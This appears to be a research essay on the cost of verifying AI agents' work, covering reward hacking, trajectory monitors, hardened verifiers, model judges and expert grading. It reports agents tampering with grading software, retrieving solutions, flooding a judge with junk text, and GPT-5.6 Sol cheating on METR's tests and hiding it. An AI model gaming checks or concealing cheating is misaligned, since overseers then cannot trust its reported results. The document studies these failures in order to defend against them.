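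Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep revising their checks. They work on the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, and their evidence comes from training the company's models.

For coding tasks, the team used tests from past pull requests, as SWE-bench does. It first closed the obvious gaps by deleting later changes from each project's history and cutting off the internet where a task didn't need it. It then reviewed one model's runs, 60.0% of which passed. Among runs that tampered with the grading software, 41.5% passed. But 4% of runs retrieved a copy of the solution, and 72.3% of those passed, so a model could still gain by finding new gaps after the known ones were closed.

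The team's answer was a monitor that examines the whole trajectory:

1. The monitor goes through each run's commands, network use and edits, looking for patterns on a list of known shortcuts.
2. If it finds one, the training program reduces the run's reward.
3. After each stage of training, the team samples recent runs, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor.
4. A reviewing agent looks through the sample for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the list for the next stage.

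The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without setting off the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but set off the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A lab that looked only at test results would choose the model trained without the monitor. That model's pass rate could stay high late in training even as its rate of clean passes fell sharply.

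The 60.5% figure is uncertain because the monitor that shaped the training also decided which passes were clean. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. The experiment also compares a regularly revised monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the revisions contributed. It supports checking the agent's trajectory as well as its test results, but it doesn't show that every fixed check must fail.

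The Qwen team doesn't report what the monitor cost. If a model read each trajectory at the 7 cents estimated in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, monitoring would add about $22 per task over 320 runs. With monitoring included, a test that costs a third of a cent to run would cost about 7 cents per run, about the same as the cheap version of Sauron. A program that searched for the listed patterns would cost much less, and the main expense would be the reviews between stages. At 7 cents each, reviewing 1,000 runs would cost $70, which could be spread across all the tasks in that stage.

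### Measuring the damage with an exact check

Researchers usually have to judge reward hacking with another imperfect grader. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by choosing a task whose true score a program can compute. A set of rules allows or blocks an agent's action depending on ten features, such as which tool it wants to use and what authorisation it has. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features determine each decision. The model being trained has to explain a decision by naming those features. Its true score is an F1 score, which falls if it leaves out features that matter or adds ones that don't.

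The researchers then built faulty versions of this check and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each for 150 steps. They also scored every run with the exact check, but did not use those scores in training. One faulty version tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so a model could always pass by naming more features. If three features matter and the model names them plus five others, the faulty check gives full marks, but the F1 score is only about 0.55.

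| What the check rewarded in training | Final score on that check | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | – | 0.87 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Leaving out no important feature | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Stating the right decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The model's exact score before training was 0.73. Training with the two checks that ignored surplus features made its explanations worse, even though those checks gave near-perfect scores. The check on the decision alone soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. Some faults did no harm. For example, a check that couldn't distinguish a few similar features still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

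Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training. They gave each check pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The check for "enough features" did so in 21% of pairs, and the check that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. Knowing whether a check was too generous or too strict, along with a short trial run, helped them predict what kind of damage it would do. A laboratory could test its own checks this way, but it would first need examples whose true quality it knows.

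The same test shows that a check can go out of date even if no agent tries to game it. Removing one rule from the check's copy of the rule set changed 10% of all decisions, and removing another changed 2%. A shop that changes its refund policy would have to update every check that relies on the old policy.

These results come from models of about 4 billion parameters, one training method and one kind of task. The check for "enough features" did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage was too large to attribute to chance. The amount of damage varied, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A laboratory therefore can't use the experiment to predict how quickly a much larger agent would exploit a test suite.

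### Attacking a check before release

A developer can do some of this upkeep in advance by trying to cheat the check before any agent does. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, did this for a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps. Each of the 574 steps has its own verifier.

The researchers wrote submissions designed to pass without doing the work. Whenever one succeeded, they added a defence and checked that it blocked the attack and still accepted the correct reference solution. Of six successful attacks they describe, three earned a full pass by altering the recorded score, interfering with the software that runs the tests, or passing off an existing program as new work. Another attack made a cryptographic function look 194 times faster by storing earlier answers, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The verifier now changes the input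 each time it measures speed.

Expert software engineers also reviewed every task twice, partly to confirm that nobody could pass a step without completing it. Zeng and colleagues don't put a price on the attacks or the reviews in their main account. If each verifier took one hour to harden, the work would cost $57,400 at $100 an hour, or about $830 per task. Their evaluation ran nine models four times on each task, so the cost would be $23 per run. That is less than the cost of a 20-minute human review, and a person would need far longer to review runs that can last a whole day.

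Some of these defences, such as keeping the score where the agent's code can't change it, can protect every task, while others have to be written for one particular test. Neither kind protects against an attack that nobody thought of, so hardening a check can postpone upkeep but can't remove the need for it.

### Model judges can be gamed too

Replacing a test with a model judge doesn't avoid the problem. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. The benchmark's verifier compares each action that changes something with a list of correct actions. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of a reply.

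When the researchers trained an agent with this verifier, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless text that looked like code. This overwhelmed the model judge, which accepted the answers. The researchers added a second judgement, of the answer's style, and the tactic no longer worked in later experiments.

They also tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled. It agreed with the labels on 98% of them, compared with 72% for a model judge that did all the checking. However, the runs came from various models attempting the benchmark normally, so this doesn't show how accurate the verifier would be on an agent that had been rewarded in training for fooling it.

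The Qwen team found a similar weakness when it trained models to build web pages. When the judge looked only at screenshots and source code, the models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Training with a judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this and produced better models.

Judges don't always fail in this way. In one of their faulty checks, Arunkumar and colleagues used a language model to find the features named in each explanation, and training with that check did no harm. But their training was short and their model was small.

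Revising a judge's instructions can also make the judge less accurate. The Qwen team had an agent choose the best of up to four programs written from the same description, then compared its choice with the results of hidden tests. Over four versions of the instructions, the share of correct choices rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%. Maintaining a judge therefore includes keeping a set of runs with known verdicts to test each revision on.

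### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a program does the scoring, someone may still have to examine the runs. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited.

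The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs. Buntz (2026) reports the 71-hour figure in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

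An automatic score that accepted every pass would have given the highest figure, about 24 times the lowest. To get the other two figures, METR had to decide in which runs the model had cheated. It had access to the model's raw reasoning and found runs in which the model had uncovered information about hidden tests or extracted the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide what it had done, which would make such a review harder.

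Identifying the cheating didn't produce a reliable estimate either, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the run out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. The only remedy may be to fix those tasks and run the model again.

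METR believes that the wording of the task and of the agent software's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may prevent some cheating cheaply. Catching the rest requires reviewing the passing runs, but not the failed ones, since they gained nothing by cheating. Having people spend 20 minutes on each of 300 passing runs would cost $10,000 at $100 an hour.

### Comparing the price of upkeep

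Published work gives a better idea of what it costs to correct accidental mistakes in tests than to defend tests against gaming. Aggarwal and Hu's main round of repairs cost $7 for 108 tasks, while OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified probably cost about $83 per task in reviewers' time. Neither the Qwen team nor Froger and colleagues give the cost of repairing a check that an agent had learned to game. To compare graders, a buyer would need to know the cost of each repair, how many runs took place before the next repair, and how many tasks shared the repair.

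Until developers publish such records, the audit gives a rough figure. Suppose a laboratory spends $83 rechecking a task after every 64 runs, which Mechanize estimates is one use of the task. Upkeep then costs $1.30 per run. A $200 check that replaces the expensive version of Sauron would still pay for itself, but after 119 runs instead of 67. If it replaced the 8-cent version, it would lose money on every run unless that judge needed nearly as much upkeep.

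## Which kinds of task resist advance checking

Repairing a check or defending it against shortcuts helps only if someone could write the check in the first place. Benchmark builders often leave out work that is hard to write checks for. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give this omission as one reason AI's benchmark scores have grown faster than its effect on the economy.

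Tasks are hard to check in advance for different reasons, so a fix for one may not help with another. For example, a better sensor can help show whether a robot has folded a shirt, but not whether a client will like a logo.

### Work that takes a professional to judge

Two consultants can write equally good reports for the same client with different structures, charts and recommendations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, grades work like this by having experts compare finished pieces. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

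The experts graded a subset of 220 tasks. Each expert received a request from their own occupation, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. They considered correctness along with structure, style, appearance and relevance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A rubric's author would have to decide in advance how to weigh a clear layout against a correct calculation, and that choice could determine which model came first.

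Each comparison took over an hour on average. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a first review takes 109 minutes and costs $86, about a quarter of the $361 cost of having an expert do the task. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at each task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, or about $170,000 at $86 each. Experts can probably judge a second attempt at a familiar task faster, which would lower the total, but the $86 is based on median wages, and people with this much experience usually earn more.

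The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, the researchers gave full credit when two graders reached the same verdict and half credit when one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. Choosing a winner at random would score 50%, so the automated grader's margin above chance was about three-quarters of a second expert's.

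These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably because, for example, it had no internet access or processed sounds other than speech poorly. It also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading.

OpenAI has since tested models on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but does not explain how OpenAI graded the work. The gain is hard to interpret without knowing whether it reflects experts' preferences or a model's.

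### Freelance projects graded by hand

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. They first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but an agent's work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Human evaluators therefore judge each piece as a whole. An evaluator reads the client's brief, compares the agent's work with the freelancer's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, the evaluator forgives similar flaws in the agent's. A majority of three evaluators decides the result, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

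Evaluations took only 11.4 minutes on average, partly because evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw. Three evaluations take about 34 minutes and cost $57 at $100 an hour, or about $13,700 for all 240 projects. In 2025, producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, so grading it cost about 24 times as much. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, acknowledges that manual grading makes it hard to test new agents often.

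Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because almost every project failed. The best agent passed only 2.5%. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every success, and two of them regraded work on 50 random projects without finding a wrong rejection. These audits are more informative, but a sample of 50 still allows for wrong rejections in up to 5.8% of cases, so the best agent's true pass rate could have been about 8%.

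Agents have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the highest rate at 16.1% when it covered the update in July.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the evaluators with a model judge that opens both deliverables in real applications. It set the judge's pass mark so that the judge's average for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. It then used the same pass mark on two newer models:

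| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

At least 65% of the judge's passes for GPT-5.5 and at least 55% of those for Opus 4.8 were false, even if it passed every project that people passed. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. A laboratory could use it to check whether a new version has improved, but not to decide whether a client would accept the work.

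Such a judge can miss defects. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this, and models are still poor at operating 3D software.

Rubrics may work better when an organisation writes them for its own work. Hong and colleagues use a rubric to grade models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's staff already know what they would accept from a colleague, whereas the Remote Labor Index has to reconstruct the standards of hundreds of clients.

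### Harm that nobody listed

A checker can look for harm that its author expects, such as a deleted order. Patwardhan and colleagues tested for unexpected harm without having to list each task's possible mistakes in advance. They had experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's work. The experts rated about 3% of these as catastrophic, a category for work that could do serious damage if used, which covers insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and suggesting something physically dangerous.

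GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so these failures made up at most 2% of all its deliverables. But rare failures can account for much of W, the cost of wrong verdicts. Suppose one deliverable in 60 has a failure that would cost $10,000 if nobody caught it. Without review, the average loss would be $167 per deliverable, so an $86 review would pay for itself if it caught just over half of those failures.

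The same reasoning applies to side effects in software, such as one agent's upload of a secret key in OSWorld 2.0. A developer can prevent some of these by limiting the agent's permissions, without predicting every way the agent might misuse them. However, an agent that is allowed to send emails can still send an insulting one.

### Answers that change

If an agent is asked to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus on a live property website, a new listing can make the stored answer wrong within minutes. On a copy of the site, the answer stays the same until somebody changes the data. A checker for the live site could repeat the search just after the agent finishes, but someone would have to repair it whenever the site changed its layout, and the site might block it.

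Tasks on live websites are hard to check in advance because the correct answer can change. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding projects that involve a client's live service, such as testing its website. OSWorld 2.0 instead uses its own copies of websites. This keeps the answer stable, but the score doesn't measure whether an agent can handle a redesigned page, a site that blocks it or an item that sells out during the run.

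### Slow and physical outcomes

Search-engine optimisation, which means raising a website's position in search results, can take a long time to show an effect, so Mazeika and colleagues also left it out. A program could immediately check that each page has a title and a description, but this would only show that the agent followed common advice, not that more people found the site.

Physical work can be hard to check even when the outcome is immediate. In simulation, a program can read the exact positions of a bowl and a plate and return true if the bowl is on the plate. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robots, list such checks of the final state as usable only in simulation. They give several reasons why physical work is harder to verify than code or mathematics:

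- A real robot's success usually has to be inferred from cameras and other imperfect sensors.
- Each trial occupies a real robot, so a laboratory can't cheaply run thousands of them.
- One wrong movement can damage the robot, so a verdict at the end may come too late.
- Two successful runs can differ in safety and quality, which a simple pass or fail doesn't show.

A written rule can measure how far a run passes or misses. Suppose a gripper must close within 25 cm of a table. If it closes 10 cm away, it passes by 15 cm, and if it closes 30 cm away, it misses by 5 cm. A program can calculate this margin for every run with very little computation. But the verdict depends on the measurement, and a sensor that reads 6 cm too low would turn the second result into a pass.

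Wan and colleagues compare graders by how cheap, early and frequent their verdicts are, and by how informative a high score is about the task. Across the survey, verdicts that are easier to get tend to be less informative. A person watching the robot comes closest to judging what its owner wanted, but is expensive. A trained model can score every moment of a run, but may make mistakes in situations unlike its training examples. A robot's own confidence is easy to read, but is only indirectly related to success. In the cost formula, moving to a cheaper grader lowers v but tends to raise W.

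Simulating the robot's surroundings reduces the cost of trials, but someone has to check the simulation against real trials as well as judge the result. Some researchers use a model to generate a video of what the robot would do, and a person then judges from the video whether the task succeeded. If the video shows the robot holding a bowl that the real robot would have dropped, the robot looks better than it is.

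### Research without a known answer

PaperBench's experts could write criteria for results because the papers had already reported those results. A new research question has no reported results to work from. Tests can show that the code runs and that the statistics are calculated correctly, but not that the experiment answers the question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished machine-learning research. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. One case was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and had a similar outcome.

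A grader that checked only the engineering could have passed both projects. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. A larger study could add reviewers who know the field but have no stake in the original work, but it would cost more because each reviewer would have to understand a new problem before judging the answer.

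### Work done once

Some tasks would be easy to check, but the check would cost more than it saved. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost its client $200, and Barber and Denain report that a training task with its grader usually costs at least that much. A client who needs one ring design at that price would therefore pay as much for the check as for the design.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what it costs to have a model try a task once, have an expert review the result, and have the expert redo the task if the result isn't good enough:

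expected cost = model's fee + review + (1 − s) × cost of doing the task by hand

Here s is the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 had an s of 39% and cost about 76 cents per task, so the expected cost was

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

Trying the model first and reviewing its output saves $54 compared with paying an expert $361 to do the whole task. The review costs more than 100 times as much as the model, so this approach saves money only if the model succeeds at least 24% of the time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have cost more than having an expert do the work.

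A $200 check makes little sense for a single attempt because it would replace an $86 review. It would break even by the third attempt, but only if it judged the work as well as the expert. But review becomes a larger share of the cost as models improve. If a model succeeded 80% of the time at the same price, the expected cost would fall to $159, and review would make up more than half of it.

### Turning part of a task into a check

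A task that resists a complete check may still have parts that a program can verify. In a sample of about 400 evaluations from the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 35.7% were incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Some had both faults, so between 36% and 53% of deliverables had at least one.

If a program caught all of these first, people would review only about half to two-thirds of the deliverables. The saving in time would be smaller, because an evaluator can reject an empty file in seconds. Newer agents probably also make fewer such mistakes. A judge would still have to assess the remaining faults, such as poor drawing or a house that changes appearance between pictures.

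Separate checks can miss qualities that are hard to specify, as the detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index did. The way a benchmark combines its checks can also hide differences in quality. On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, according to IBTimes UK, one serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score to zero. This suits a profession in which one false citation can discredit a whole document, but the score no longer distinguishes an excellent document with one serious error from a worthless one.

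Another option is to narrow the task until it has one answer. An analyst writing an investment memo, for example, first has to find the right figures. AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests this step with questions such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. A program can check the answer against a stored number, but the test no longer measures whether the agent can decide which figures matter to an investor.

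Precise instructions can also remove part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these versions because it struggled to work out the missing context. A benchmark with complete instructions would not reveal this weakness.

Most tasks in RE-Bench, METR's 2024 benchmark of research engineering, have a single scoring function. In one, the agent has to make a training program run faster without changing what it does. The score depends on the running time, so even a small improvement automatically earns partial credit. However, the task's author has already chosen the goal and how to measure it, so the score doesn't show whether the agent could have chosen a worthwhile goal. Replicating a paper has no equally convenient measure, so Starace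 and colleagues used a rubric to give partial credit.

A question's author can also create Wei's asymmetry of verification on purpose by starting from the answer, as OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of hard web searches, does. For example, the author might pick a little-known film and ask for the one whose director once taught chemistry, whose lead actor was born in Oslo and whose premiere took place during a strike. Finding the film could take hours, but checking its title takes seconds.

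The question writer knows that the chosen film fits but may not know whether another one does too, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. Questions built this way always have a short answer that somebody already knows. They test persistence and skill in searching, but not whether an agent can weigh conflicting sources, write a useful explanation or recognise that a question has no answer.

### Placing a new task

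A developer can ask these questions before paying for a check:

1. How many times will the check be used?
2. Could competent people agree on what would pass before seeing any work?
3. Can a program read the necessary evidence when the run ends?
4. How soon could a correct answer become wrong?
5. What is the most expensive mistake that the check could miss?

Suppose a chain of twelve shops wants an agent to match each shop's bank statement with its accounts every month. The same check can serve all twelve shops. Accountants can agree in advance that every payment must match exactly one entry and that the totals must be equal, and a program can read both records. Past statements don't change, though the bank may occasionally change the file format. The most expensive mistake might be matching a fraudulent payment to a false invoice, so a person should still examine large or unusual payments.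 If the check costs $400 and replaces a 20-minute review at $100 an hour, it pays for itself after 12 statements, which is one month's work.

One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice recording. A program can confirm that the video plays, has the right length and contains the recording. It can't determine whether the animation builds trust in the company, and two good designers might disagree about what would do so before seeing any drafts. The client needs only one advertisement, so it makes sense to watch the draft, which takes a minute and would be necessary anyway before paying to broadcast it.

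A laboratory that used the same request for 320 training runs would have reason to spend more in advance. It could reject broken files with a program and compare the remaining videos with a model judge. It would also need people to review a sample of the winners throughout training, because the Remote Labor Index's judge overrated exactly the models it had not seen before.
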